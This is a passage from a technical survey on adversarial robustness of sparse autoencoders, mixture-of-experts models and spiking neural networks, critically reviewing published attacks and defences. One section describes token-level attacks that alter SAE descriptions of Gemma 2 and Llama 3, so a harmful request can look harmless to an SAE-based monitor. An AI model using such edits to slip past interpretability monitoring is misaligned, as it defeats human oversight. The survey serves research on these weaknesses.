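z = φ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

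The function φ sets most entries of z to zero, for example by keeping only the k largest. Researchers call the entries latents and try to match each one to a concept. Like sparse coding, an SAE rebuilds its input from a few dictionary directions, but it computes the code in a single pass without competition between units.

Gorton and Lewis trained SAEs on ResNet-18 image classifiers that had been adversarially trained with L2 budgets from 0 to 5. With the same number of active latents, the SAEs reconstructed the more robust networks' activations with less error. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they have no other hypothesis for the lower error. But lower error is weak evidence of less overlap between features, because activations that vary in fewer directions should also be easier to reconstruct, even if features overlap more within those directions. In one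 of Stevinson and colleagues' experiments, stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) reduced the effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6, and the correlation between overlaps and attacks rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

Gorton and Lewis also counted active latents in the last stage of ResNet-18. The average was 126 for clean images, 128 under FGSM and 351 under PGD. Interference would produce an increase like the one under PGD, but random noise of the same size might also activate extra latents, and they do not report that comparison. They acknowledge that they can't tell how much of a real network's vulnerability superposition causes, because they have no way to change the superposition in it.

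### Features with a single meaning

A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts and monosemantic if it responds to one. Superposition is a popular explanation for polysemantic units, so representations with monosemantic units might be more robust. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Beyond Interpretability* with ResNet-18 networks trained on unlabelled images. They obtained monosemantic features either by adding an SAE that kept 256 latents active or by allowing only non-negative features during training. They then froze the features and trained a linear classifier on them.

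| ImageNet-100 features | Correct training labels | 90% of training labels randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8% | 34.4% |
| SAE | 66.2% | 45.9% |
| Non-negative training | 66.7% | 48.1% |

This table concerns wrong labels during training, not disturbed inputs. In separate tests, Zhang and colleagues trained on clean images and added uniform or Gaussian noise to the test images. Both kinds of monosemantic features gave higher accuracy than ordinary features, and the advantage grew with the noise. These features also did better on sketches and on images with altered textures. But both methods make the features sparse as well as monosemantic, so the experiments cannot separate the two effects.

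None of these tests used an adversarial attack, and the theory offered for them does not extend easily to one. The theory involves two concepts with values x₁ and x₂, where the correct class depends on which is larger. The monosemantic feature is x₁ and the polysemantic one is x₁ − x₂. The polysemantic feature separates the classes better when the labels are correct, but the monosemantic feature is better once at least a quarter are flipped.

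The class averages in the proof also give the distance an attacker must move a typical input to reach the midpoint between the classes. In L2 distance, this is 0.20 for the monosemantic feature and 0.26 for the polysemantic one. In L∞ distance, it is 0.20 and 0.19, respectively. The monosemantic feature, which tolerates more label noise, is therefore easier to attack under L2 and slightly harder to attack under L∞.

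### Sparse activations and mixtures of experts

*The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* found that transformers have sparse activations after ordinary training, even when the training labels or inputs are random. Sparse activity therefore does not show that a transformer has learned meaningful features, let alone robust ones. Keeping only the k largest activations made the transformers less sensitive to noisy training data and brought their confidence closer to their accuracy, in addition to the gain on corrupted inputs. These benefits concern noise and corruption that were not designed to fool the network. Keeping the top k also creates the jumps that misled gradient attacks on k-WTA, so a test of adversarial robustness would need an attack that these jumps do not mislead.

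A mixture-of-experts model applies sparsity to whole blocks of a network. A small router scores the blocks, called experts, and sends each input to only a few of them. A slight change in the scores can switch the input to a different expert, and this switch has no useful gradient. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* (2022) used Auto-PGD, which follows gradients and so might miss some of these switches. An adaptive attack should also try to change the router's selection directly.

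An attack may succeed without changing the router's choice, though. *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (2025) measured the robustness of the router and the experts separately in models with four experts. The experts' robust accuracy fell below 4% on CIFAR-10 at an attack budget of 8/255 and below 30% on TinyImageNet at 2/255. The router was much more robust, which the paper attributes to its simpler architecture, but it gives little protection if the experts it selects are this fragile. This result does not conflict with T5's advantage with fewer than half its experts active, because that advantage was on noisy text rather than under attack.

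### Stable outputs and stable descriptions

An SAE used to interpret a network takes no part in the network's computation. An attack can therefore change the network's output, the SAE's description of the network's internal state, or both, so researchers have to test the robustness of each separately.

Putting the SAE's reconstruction back into the network makes later layers compute from it, which might filter out an attack. Stevinson and colleagues tried this with the image encoder of CLIP, a model that relates images to text, using SAEs that described 768 dimensions with 49,152 latents. They selected images that CLIP classified correctly before an attack with an L∞ budget of 0.02 and misclassified after it, so the accuracies in the table are not robust accuracies over a whole test set.

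| Input | No SAE | SAE at layer 5 | SAE at layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100% | 99% | 86% |
| Random noise | 98% | 98% | 85% |
| Adversarial | 0% | 1% | 11% |

At layer 5, the SAE's reconstruction preserved nearly everything, including the attack. At layer 11, it corrected 11% of the attacked images but caused errors on 14% of the clean ones. The 11% may overstate the protection, because the attack targeted CLIP without the SAE. An attacker who knew about the SAE could compute gradients through both.

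Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, attacked the description instead. They tested SAEs for the language models Gemma 2 and Llama 3 8B, and allowed the attacker to replace one token (a word or part of a word) or to add one at the end. Their search works as follows:

1. It computes the gradient of a smooth loss on the SAE's activations to find promising replacement tokens.
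2. It samples a batch of edited inputs from these tokens.
3. It runs the edited inputs through the model and SAE, measures the actual change in the active latents and keeps the best edit for the next round.

The third step matters because the set of active latents changes in jumps. The attack uses the gradient only to find candidates, so it can succeed even when the gradient is a poor guide.

Li, Srinivas and colleagues tested some attacks meant to turn a single latent on or off, and others meant to make an input's description resemble that of an unrelated text. For the second kind, they measured overlap, the share of the most active latents that the two texts had in common. In one example, replacing a single token doubled the overlap. They report that the attacks worked in most settings without notably changing the language model's own activations.

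This combination is a problem for using SAEs to monitor models. In one of the datasets, the original texts were harmful instructions and the targets were harmless prompts. An edit could make a harmful request look more harmless in the SAE's features while the model processes it much as before, so the model's output might not reveal the change.

Two features of the test could exaggerate the instability. The framework assumes that a small edit changes the meaning only slightly, but some of the texts had only five to ten tokens, and replacing one can change the meaning a lot. The description should then change too. The overlap measure also ignores how active each latent is, so exchanging two weak latents counts as much as exchanging two strong ones. The small change in the model's own activations is evidence against the first explanation, but not against the second.

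A useful description also has to change when the relevant concept does. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched the latents of SAEs for two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, to concepts that people had labelled, then altered specific attributes to check whether the latents responded accordingly. SAEs with more latents relative to the size of the original representation sometimes responded less accurately. The test used targeted changes of meaning rather than adversarial attacks, but the results suggest that adding latents does not reliably make an SAE's description more faithful.

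## Discretised inputs and leaky spiking neurons

The sparse networks discussed so far still pass on continuous numbers. Sharmin and colleagues based the original case for the robustness of spiking networks on two features, binary inputs and leaky neurons. They argued that coding an image as spikes hides small changes to it, and that leaky neurons weaken the changes that get through.

### The original comparison

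For each architecture, Sharmin and colleagues compared a dense network with two SNNs that received their images through a Poisson encoder. To make the converted SNN, they kept the dense network's weights, replaced the ReLUs with integrate-and-fire neurons, which have no leak, and tuned the thresholds so that the firing rates matched the ReLU outputs. The rates must be averaged over many time steps to match, so this network ran for up to 2,500. To make the trained SNN, they started from a converted one and trained it for 15 epochs with surrogate gradients, using a leak factor of 0.99 and only 100 or 200 time steps.

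The table shows accuracy under seven-step PGD with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The transfer attacks came from a separately trained dense network of the same architecture.

| Network and dataset | Attack | Dense | Converted SNN | Trained SNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG5, CIFAR-10 | None | 90.0% | 89.9% | 89.3% |
| VGG5, CIFAR-10 | White-box | 1.8% | 1.7% | 3.8% |
| VGG5, CIFAR-10 | Transfer | 9.3% | 9.6% | 16.0% |
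| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | None | 88.0% | 87.5% | 86.1% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | White-box | 1.9% | 1.4% | 4.9% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Transfer | 41.5% | 41.6% | 46.5% |
| VGG11, CIFAR-100 | None | 67.1% | 66.8% | 64.4% |
| VGG11, CIFAR-100 | White-box | 8.5% | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| VGG11, CIFAR-100 | Transfer | 15.6% | 15.8% | 16.5% |

The converted SNN was no more robust than the dense network, so spikes alone did not help. The trained SNN had a clear advantage only under transfer attacks on CIFAR-10. Under white-box attack on CIFAR-10, all the networks scored below the 10% accuracy expected from guessing, and on CIFAR-100 the dense network was more robust than the trained SNN.

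Even the transfer advantage is uncertain. Sharmin and colleagues report a second set of VGG5 results for what appears to be the same transfer test. The FGSM accuracies match the first set almost exactly, but under PGD the converted SNN, which was supposed to lack the robustness, scored highest at 11.6%, compared with 9.7% for the trained SNN and 4.7% for the dense network.

The second set also shows that attacks built on SNNs were weak. Sharmin and colleagues attacked SNNs by using surrogate gradients for the neurons and treating the Poisson encoder as if it passed on each pixel's brightness unchanged. PGD examples built this way on one trained SNN reduced another trained SNN's accuracy to 17.0%, while examples built on a dense network reduced it to 9.7%. Normally, the SNN's examples would be expected to do more damage because the two SNNs are more alike. The surrogate gradient therefore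 probably missed damaging directions, in which case the white-box accuracy figures for the trained SNN are too high.

### How few time steps coarsen the input

A Poisson encoder that runs for T steps can represent a pixel's brightness only as a whole number of spikes out of T, and that number is random. The table compares the random variation in the spike count for a pixel of brightness 0.5 with the average number of spikes an attack adds by raising that brightness by 8/255.

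| Time steps | Spikes added by the attack | Standard deviation of the count |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| 150 | 4.7 | 6.1 |
| 2,000 | 62.7 | 22.4 |

The attack's effect grows in proportion to the number of time steps, T, while the random variation grows only in proportion to √T. The change in a single pixel is mostly lost in the variation after 50 steps but stands out clearly after 2,000. Averaging over many steps therefore recovers the pixel's precise brightness, including whatever the attacker added. Sharmin and colleagues give this as the reason the converted SNN behaves like the dense network it came from.

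A network combines many pixels, however, and an attacker changes them together, so random coarsening that hides the change in each pixel has almost no effect on the sum. For the earlier linear classifier with 3,072 weights of ±0.01, if every pixel has a brightness of about 0.5, Poisson coding over 50 steps gives the output a standard deviation of 0.04, while the L∞ attack shifts it by 0.96.

Fixed rounding concentrates an attack in fewer pixels without making it smaller overall. Suppose an encoder rounds brightness to four levels (2 bits) spaced 0.33 apart, pixel values are spread evenly, and the attacker raises them all by 8/255. About 91% of the pixels round to the same level as before, but the other 9% move up by 0.33, so the average change is still 8/255. This rounding could still help a network that tolerates scattered large changes better than small ones everywhere.

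Sharmin and colleagues tested the effect of the number of time steps on VGG5, using CIFAR-10 images rounded to 16 levels. When they reduced the number from 150 to 50, the trained SNN's accuracy under attack rose by about five points, while its clean accuracy fell from 88.9% to 87.5%. The converted SNN's accuracy under attack hardly changed between 300 and 2,000 steps, but rose from about 21% to 28% when the input was rounded more coarsely, to four levels. These results fit the explanation, but the attack was FGSM, which takes a single gradient step. It was transferred from another network and did not account for the encoder, so the five-point gain may only reflect how much the encoding weakens such examples.

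In *Spike timing reshapes robustness against attacks in spiking neural networks* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2023), longer runs also reduced the robustness advantage of converted SNNs. On MNIST, a converted network that stopped after 9 milliseconds of simulated time was 6.8 percentage points more accurate than its dense source under an L2 attack with a budget of 0.5. With more time, its firing rates approached the dense network's activations and its accuracy under attack fell. Ding and colleagues generated the adversarial examples using the dense source, so an attack that targeted the spiking network's own errors might have removed the advantage earlier.

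Direct coding is a useful comparison because it avoids the Poisson encoder. The first layer receives the exact pixel values at every time step, and the neurons behind it turn its output into spikes. In *Rate Coding or Direct Coding*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2022) trained direct-coded and Poisson-coded networks for 10 time steps and attacked them with FGSM and 10-step PGD. The Poisson-coded networks were up to about 20 points more accurate under attack. Kim and colleagues argue that this is because the encoder has no derivative, so the attacker has to approximate the gradient, which makes the attack ineffective. If so, the advantage is gradient masking, which an attacker could try to overcome by averaging over the encoder's random draws.

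Running a directly coded SNN for only a few time steps does not seem to be enough to make it robust. In *HIRE-SNN*, Kundu, Pedram and Beerel (2021) ran such networks for 6 to 10 steps, far fewer than Sharmin's trained SNNs. The dense network was more robust to white-box PGD in three of four comparisons. On CIFAR-100 with VGG11, the SNN had 6.2% accuracy on transferred PGD examples, compared with 15.3% for the dense network. Reducing the number of steps lowered the SNN's clean accuracy and did not improve its robustness. Any benefit of few time steps therefore seems to depend on a coarse input code, and to be absent when the attacker's change reaches the first layer at full precision.

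### What leak removes

Sharmin and colleagues explain the effect of leak with a neuron that receives the same input I at every step. After n steps without a spike, its potential is

V = I(1 + λ + λ² + … + λⁿ⁻¹) = I(1 − λⁿ)/(1 − λ)

Let r be the threshold divided by the input, V_th/I. Setting V equal to V_th and solving for n gives the time to the first spike:

n = log[1 − r(1 − λ)] / log λ

For r = 10, a neuron without leak spikes after 10 steps. With a leak factor of 0.99 it spikes after about 10.5 steps, and with 0.95 after about 13.5. The formula allows fractions of a step, but a simulated neuron would spike at the next whole step. At 0.90 the neuron never spikes, because the loss at each step grows to match the input as the potential approaches the threshold. More leak therefore means fewer spikes, which Sharmin and colleagues equate with more robustness.

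But fewer spikes do not imply a smaller response to a perturbation. The table shows the effect of an attack that makes the input 10% stronger.

| Leak factor λ | Steps to a spike, original input | Steps to a spike, stronger input | Extra spikes per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no leak) | 10.0 | 9.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.99 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 11.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.90 | never | 22.8 | 4.4 |

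The perturbation adds at least as many spikes with leak as without it. At λ = 0.90, it makes an otherwise silent neuron fire. Leak removes a perturbation only if the input stays below (1 − λ)V_th, below which the neuron can never fire. With λ = 0.90, an input that rises from 5% to 6% of the threshold has no effect, whereas a neuron without leak would fire six times in 100 steps instead of five. But the leaky neuron also loses the original five spikes, which may have carried information about the image.

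Sharmin and colleagues also passed a clean image and its adversarial version through a layer of leaky neurons. The L2 distance between the two fell from 0.6 to 0.3, while a ReLU left it unchanged. They do not report how much the layer reduced the L2 norm of the image. If that also halved, the perturbation would be as large relative to the image as before.

There is better evidence that leak protects against noise that changes from one time step to the next. A leaky neuron gives recent inputs the most weight, so it acts as a low-pass filter, which lets slow changes through and weakens fast ones. Chowdhury, Lee and Roy (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Effect of Leak in Spiking Neural Networks*, trained networks on clean images and then added Gaussian or impulse noise, drawn afresh at every time step. They compared time constants of 30 and 100 steps (leak factors of about 0.97 and 0.99)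 with no leak. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, networks with more leak kept more of their accuracy as the noise grew, and clean accuracy differed by less than a percentage point.

An adversarial change to a still image shifts each pixel's brightness, and therefore its average firing rate, by a constant amount throughout the run. Leak acts as a low-pass filter, which lets constant signals through, so the noise tests give no reason to expect that leak will stop an image attack.

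The same experiments contradict the idea that leak improves robustness by making activity sparser. On CIFAR-10, average spiking activity was 9.45% in the network with the most leak and 4.94% in the one with none, and the leaky network needed more than twice as many synaptic operations. The formula for n assumes a fixed input, but training can strengthen the weights to compensate for the leak. Sharmin and colleagues argue that their weights changed little, since every network started from the same converted one. Even so, sparsity can't be the general explanation if a leaky network is more robust to noise while spiking more. Chowdhury and colleagues also found that training failed with time constants below 30, because too few spikes reached the later layers.

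The adversarial evidence for leak comes from VGG5 networks that Sharmin and colleagues trained with different leak factors. Reducing the leak factor λ to 0.95 raised accuracy under FGSM and PGD by three to six points, while clean accuracies stayed within about two points of one another. They built all these adversarial examples on a dense network. A leakier SNN differs more from that network, so the examples might transfer less well to it even if its own adversarial examples are just as close to the clean inputs. *Robust Stable Spiking Neural Networks* (2024) also notes that the search for a robust leak factor was manual.

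Kundu and colleagues could not confirm that leak generally helps directly coded networks. In a test on two images of digits, leaky neurons reduced the perturbation only for some leak factors. In VGG5, the perturbation sometimes grew from one layer to the next, whether or not the network classified the image correctly. They conclude that the effect of leak depends on the weights, the threshold and the number of time steps.

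### Choosing a threshold and a time window

El-Allami, Marchisio and colleagues (2020), in *Securing Deep Spiking Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks through Inherent Structural Parameters*, varied the threshold and the number of time steps together. They trained a spiking version of LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on MNIST for each combination and attacked the ones that learned the task with white-box PGD. Similar clean accuracy did not mean similar results under attack:

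- With a threshold of 0.25 and 56 steps, accuracy fell from 95% to 8% at ε = 1.
- With a threshold of 0.75 and 72 steps, it fell from 97% to about 91% at the same budget.
- With a threshold of 1 and 48 steps, the SNN was up to 85 points more accurate than the conventional LeNet-5.
- With a threshold of 2.25 and 56 steps, it was less accurate than the conventional network.

There was no steady trend in either direction. Even on clean images, some combinations had less than 16% accuracy while their neighbours on the grid had more than 89%. The procedure trains one network per combination and picks the best ones after the attack, so some of the "sweet spots" may be due to chance in training.

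The size of the budgets is a larger problem. The attack formula takes signed steps, as PGD does under an L∞ limit, but El-Allami and colleagues do not specify the norm or the pixel scale. If ε is an L∞ limit and pixels run from 0 to 1, a budget of 1 is twice what an attacker needs to turn any digit solid grey, so 91% accuracy would clearly indicate gradient masking. Under an L2 limit, or with rescaled pixels, the same accuracy would be less suspicious. In a preliminary test with default settings, the conventional network was more accurate at small budgets, and the SNN overtook it only above ε = 0.5. A weak attack on the SNN would produce the same pattern.

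The threshold can affect the attack because surrogate gradients depend on it. In the version that Kim and colleagues use, the derivative of a spike with respect to the potential u is

max(0, 1 − |u − V_th| / V_th)

This is 1 when u equals the threshold, and 0 when u is at most 0 or at least twice the threshold. An attacker gets no gradient through a neuron in either of these zero ranges, although a large enough change to the input would still alter the neuron's output. Adjusting the threshold therefore changes both the function the network computes and the number of neurons that pass a gradient to the attacker. A search over thresholds that scores each network by its accuracy under PGD may select networks with uninformative gradients.

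The same difficulty applies to defences that move neurons away from their thresholds. Wang and colleagues, who consider neurons near the threshold the main weakness, combine such a constraint with noise in the membrane potential. Without noise, an attack that raises a potential from 0.01 below the threshold to 0.01 above it makes a silent neuron spike. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, the same attack raises the probability of a spike only from 46% to 54%. The noise therefore changes the function itself, at least on average, by smoothing the neuron's response. But testing the defence requires an attack that averages over the noise and can also find directions through neurons that the constraint has pushed out of the surrogate gradient's range.

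### HIRE-SNN

Since the benefits of Poisson coding were missing from directly coded networks, Kundu and colleagues tried to produce robustness through training. Ordinary training shows an SNN the same image at every time step and updates the weights at the end. Their method, HIRE-SNN, divides the run into periods, usually two, and alters the image between them:

1. During the first period, the network sees the image plus a perturbation left over from the previous batch.
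2. The algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, thresholds, leak factors and pixels.
3. It updates the network and moves each pixel's perturbation a small step in the direction of the gradient's sign, within a fixed limit.
4. During the second period, the network sees the newly perturbed image, and the algorithm updates the network again.

The limit was 0.013 for VGG5 and 0.025 for VGG11, compared with a test budget of 0.031. The method is a light form of adversarial training that fits the attack into time steps the SNN would use anyway. It took no longer than ordinary SNN training and used up to about 25% less memory.

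The table gives accuracy under white-box PGD with seven steps and a budget of 8/255, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Architecture and dataset | Dense | Ordinary SNN | HIRE-SNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG5, CIFAR-10 | 2.0% (90.2%) | 5.3% (87.9%) | 9.1% (87.5%) |
| ResNet12, CIFAR-10 | 2.0% (92.6%) | 0.2% (91.9%) | 3.8% (90.3%) |
| VGG11, CIFAR-100 | 8.2% (69.5%) | 2.9% (65.6%) | 7.5% (65.1%) |
| ResNet12, CIFAR-100 | 2.8% (61.5%) | 0.6% (61.9%) | 5.3% (58.9%) |

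HIRE-SNN did better than the ordinary SNN each time, by about four or five points. It beat the dense network by at most about seven points, and on VGG11 it was slightly behind. The largest claimed gain is 25 points over the dense network, for VGG5 under FGSM. PGD still reduced the VGG5 HIRE-SNN's accuracy to 9.1%.

This gain seems to come from the adversarial noise rather than the spikes. When Kundu and colleagues replaced the crafted perturbation with Gaussian noise of similar size, robustness did not noticeably improve. The dense networks in the table had no adversarial training, so a fair comparison would need a dense network trained on adversarial perturbations of the same size.

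Kundu and colleagues checked HIRE-SNN for gradient masking with five tests based on Athalye and colleagues' work. PGD was stronger than FGSM, white-box attacks were stronger than transfer attacks, and accuracy fell to about zero at large budgets. They counted the fifth test as passed because gradient attacks sometimes succeeded, although they did not run the random search for adversarial examples that it requires. When they increased the number of PGD steps, VGG5's accuracy levelled off only after about 40 steps, so the seven-step figures in the table overstate its robustness.

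HIRE-SNN argues that if the robustness came from incorrect gradients, more attack steps would have broken it completely. SAP is a counterexample, because extra iterations failed against it until the attack used a better gradient. Taking more steps does not correct errors in the surrogate gradient, and later attacks on HIRE-SNN have used gradients better suited to spiking networks.

### Codes based on spike timing

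Poisson and direct coding represent brightness by an average over time, while a timing code represents it by when a neuron spikes. In time-to-first-spike coding, a pixel of brightness X spikes once, at step (1 − X)T, so bright pixels spike early. Ding and colleagues also designed a synchronised rate code, in which a pixel starts spiking at that step and continues until the end of the run, so brighter pixels still spike more but all the spike trains end together.

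Both codes round brightness to a time step. With the synchronised code and T = 10, a pixel of brightness 0.62 spikes from step 4 onwards, and brightening it by 8/255 doesn't change its spikes. A pixel of brightness 0.68 also starts at step 4, but the same increase makes it start at step 3, which adds a spike. As with rounding to a few levels, the code removes the change in most pixels and enlarges it in the rest.

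In a three-layer MNIST network converted from a dense one, the synchronised code gave 96.41% accuracy under an L2 PGD attack with a budget of 0.5, well above Poisson and direct coding. In trained SNNs, Ding and colleagues found that time-to-first-spike input gave high accuracy on transferred FGSM examples, whether they read the network's answer from firing rates or from the first output spike. They also tested networks on photographs of stop signs with adversarial stickers. A dense network recognised 27.8% and the best-reported SNN 55.6%, but that SNN used direct input and rate-based output, so the improvement can't be due to a timing code.

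Most of these attacks came from dense networks that read pixel values directly. Ding and colleagues chose them for fairness and because they considered attacks designed for SNNs immature. They call robustness to SNN-specific attacks an open question. They also found that attacks that used the SNNs' own approximate gradients were weaker than attacks on a dense network, as in Sharmin's experiments. No combination of input and output codes resisted every kind of perturbation they tried.

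Bagheri, Simeone and Rajendran (2018) had reached the opposite conclusion in *Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks*, using a white-box attacker. They trained two-layer SNNs on small images of handwritten digits and let the attacker add, remove or flip individual input spikes. At each step, a greedy search made the one change that most favoured a chosen wrong class. Because the neurons fired with a probability that the attacker could calculate, the search needed no surrogate gradient.

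Time-to-first-spike coding was much less robust than rate coding against this attacker, because removing a pixel's only spike erases the pixel. In a two-class test with 2,048 input positions, five flips reduced a time-coded network to 34.2% accuracy, while a rate-coded network still had 45% after ten. Reading the answer from the first output spike helped against added and flipped spikes but made removals more harmful, because they could stop the correct neuron from firing. Adversarial training raised the rate-coded network's accuracy after ten flips from 45% to 87%, a larger effect than either choice of code had.

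The difference between these studies is partly due to what the attacker can change. An attacker who alters pixels can move a spike in a time-coded image but cannot delete it. With 16 time steps, a budget of 8/255 moves it by half a step on average. Bagheri and colleagues therefore show that a timing code is fragile if an attacker can change the spikes directly, but not how well it would withstand an adaptive attack on the pixels. Such an attack would have to account for the encoder's rounding, for example by replacing it with a smooth approximation on the backward pass and checking each candidate image on the real network.

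## Surrogate gradients and attacks designed for spiking networks

The white-box results for HIRE-SNN and for the networks with tuned thresholds depend on the attacker's surrogate gradient. An attacker can replace the surrogate used in training with a different one, which doesn't change the network's predictions but may reveal adversarial examples that the attack would otherwise miss.

### The shape of the surrogate

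Wang and colleagues, who concluded that earlier work had overestimated SNN robustness, mostly attack with the arctangent surrogate:

g(x) = α / (2[1 + (παx/2)²])

Here x is the membrane potential minus the threshold, and α sets the sharpness of the curve. The area under the curve is always 1, so a larger α raises the peak and lowers the tails.

| Distance from the threshold | Gradient, α = 2 | Gradient, α = 10 |
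|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 1.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.080 |
| 1 | 0.092 | 0.020 |

Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by one such factor for each layer between the loss and the pixels. Suppose each neuron on a path is a distance of 1 from its threshold. With α = 2, four layers multiply the gradient by 7 × 10⁻⁵ and ten layers by about 4 × 10⁻¹¹. With α = 10, four layers multiply it by 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ and ten layers by about 10⁻¹⁷.

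PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient need not be a problem unless the computer rounds it to zero. A greater problem is that the gradient shrinks much more along some paths than others. Suppose one path runs through four neurons at a distance of 0.1 from their thresholds and another through four neurons at a distance of 1. With α = 2, the product of the surrogate factors is about 9,600 times as large on the first path as on the second. With α = 10, it is about 26 million times as large. An attacker using the sharper surrogate therefore learns almost nothing about the more distant neurons, although several steps of PGD might push many of them across their thresholds.

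A flat surrogate has a different fault, because it is the exact derivative of a smooth step that only approximates the neuron's real output. At 0.5 below the threshold, the real neuron outputs 0, while the smooth step outputs 0.18 with α = 2 and 0.04 with α = 10. An attacker using it therefore follows the gradient of a network whose neurons respond too early, and may find input changes that don't affect the real network. Sharpening the curve reduces this error, but the sharper the curve, the closer it gets to the true derivative, which is zero everywhere except at the threshold.

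Wang and colleagues use G(x), the area under g between −|x| and |x|, to measure how much of the gradient has vanished. For the true derivative, G is 1 at any distance from the threshold. For the surrogate, G at a distance of 1 is 0.80 with α = 2 and 0.96 with α = 10.

### One network, several surrogates

Xu and colleagues tested how much the choice of surrogate matters. They ran Auto-PGD on 1,000 correctly classified CIFAR images per network, with equal numbers from each class, and changed only the backward pass. The table shows attack success rates at an L∞ budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. The SNN in the last column was adversarially trained on extra images generated by a diffusion model.

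| Surrogate | Undefended SNN, CIFAR-10 | HIRE-SNN, CIFAR-10 | HIRE-SNN, CIFAR-100 | Adversarially trained SNN, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctangent | 94.6% | 91.1% | 95.4% | 55.4% |
| Gaussian | 90.6% | 80.7% | 95.8% | 54.4% |
| Piecewise linear | 89.9% | 80.7% | 95.9% | 54.5% |
| Sigmoid | 78.8% | 65.8% | 37.9% | 55.5% |
| Rectangular | 75.1% | 69.1% | 94.9% | 56.0% |
| Piecewise exponential | 19.6% | 31.3% | 26.2% | 40.4% |
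| Fast sigmoid | 17.4% | 93.6% | 80.8% | 34.1% |
| HIRE-SNN's own | not reported | 98.5% | 68.0% | not reported |

On the undefended SNN, the same attack with the same budget succeeded on 17.4% to 94.6% of the images, depending on the surrogate. (One sentence in the paper gives the higher figure as 64.6%, which conflicts with its table.) For HIRE-SNN on CIFAR-10, the range was 31.3% to 98.5%. Since that network's clean accuracy was 89.0%, an evaluator could have reported a robust accuracy of about 61% or about 1%.

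No surrogate was best in every case. The fast sigmoid was the weakest against the undefended SNN but the second strongest against HIRE-SNN on CIFAR-10. The piecewise exponential did badly on most of the CIFAR networks but was the strongest on ImageNet. At a budget of only 0.0062, attacks using it succeeded on 81.2% of ImageNet images against a spiking residual network, compared with 43.8% for the rectangular surrogate.

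The surrogate used to train a network is also an unreliable choice for attacking it. It worked best against HIRE-SNN on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 its attacks succeeded 28 percentage points less often than those using the piecewise linear curve.

The shape of a curve doesn't reliably predict its success. Xu and colleagues' fast sigmoid falls only from 0.5 at the threshold to 0.2 at a distance of 1, while their arctangent, the curve above with α = 2, falls from 1 to 0.09. The fast sigmoid's flatness might explain why it failed on the undefended SNN, but the ordinary sigmoid is even flatter over this range and succeeded on 78.8% of the images.

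The adversarially trained SNN withstood the attacks best, though its clean accuracy was only 66.8%. Its robust accuracy was about 44% with the least effective surrogate and 29% with the most effective. Changing the search algorithm from PGD to Auto-PGD, with the arctangent surrogate and 40 steps, raised the attack's success rate from 38.0% to 55.4% of the images. A defence that controls how information spreads over the time steps failed with every surrogate, and Auto-PGD succeeded on at least 99.1% of the images.

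Since the best surrogate varies, an attacker can repeat the attack with several surrogates and count an image as misclassified if any run succeeds. Xu and colleagues instead combine several surrogates within a single attack, Mixed Dynamic Spiking Estimation. They report that it was three times as effective as Auto-PGD against groups of adversarially trained SNNs. The attack also mixes gradients from several models so that one example can fool all of them, including dense networks. The threefold gain therefore doesn't show how much combining surrogates contributes.

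Hiding the surrogate gradient used in training would not protect a network. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) reports a 100% attack success rate on ImageNet without that information. Its method, the potential-dependent surrogate gradient (PDSG), adjusts the shape of the attack's surrogate gradient to the spread of the network's membrane potentials.

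### Gradients from firing rates

An attacker can also avoid differentiating individual spikes. Bu first tested whether trained SNNs rely on spike timing by randomly shuffling the order of each neuron's spikes, which keeps the firing rate but destroys the timing. On CIFAR-10, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every network tested. In one network with a leak factor of 0.9, it fell from 93.0% to 92.5%. Firing rates evidently carried nearly all the information these networks used.

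The rate gradient approximation attack (RGA) therefore treats each neuron as a function from its average input to its firing rate. For a constant input, the rate is one divided by the number of steps to a spike, which the formula for leaky neurons gives. Because a neuron can spike only at a whole step, the resulting curve is a staircase, and its derivative is again zero almost everywhere. Bu replaces the staircase with two straight lines. For a threshold of 1 and a leak factor of 0.9, the slopes are:

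- 0.2 for inputs from 0 to 0.1, where a constant input would never make the neuron spike;
- 0.52 for inputs from 0.1 to 2;
- 0 for all other inputs.

The backward pass then needs only one factor per layer, rather than one per layer at each time step, which also saves computation. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, 100 attack steps on 256 images took 8.0 seconds with RGA and 11.3 seconds with the basic method, which backpropagates through every time step using the training surrogate.

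RGA's clearest advantage was in single-step attacks. Against a 17-layer residual SNN on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, FGSM succeeded on 92.9% of images with RGA and 84.2% with the basic gradient. Five-step PGD succeeded on more than 99% of images with either gradient for every undefended SNN that received exact pixel values.

Bu also varied the leak factor from 0.5 to 1 and compared the SNNs with a dense network with activations rounded to a limited number of levels. Under FGSM with the basic gradient, the SNNs seemed more robust than the dense network at some leak factors and less robust at others. With RGA, the results varied less, and the attack succeeded more often on the SNNs than on the dense network at every leak factor. Leak may therefore appear to affect robustness partly because it changes the attacker's gradient.

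### Combining rate and timing

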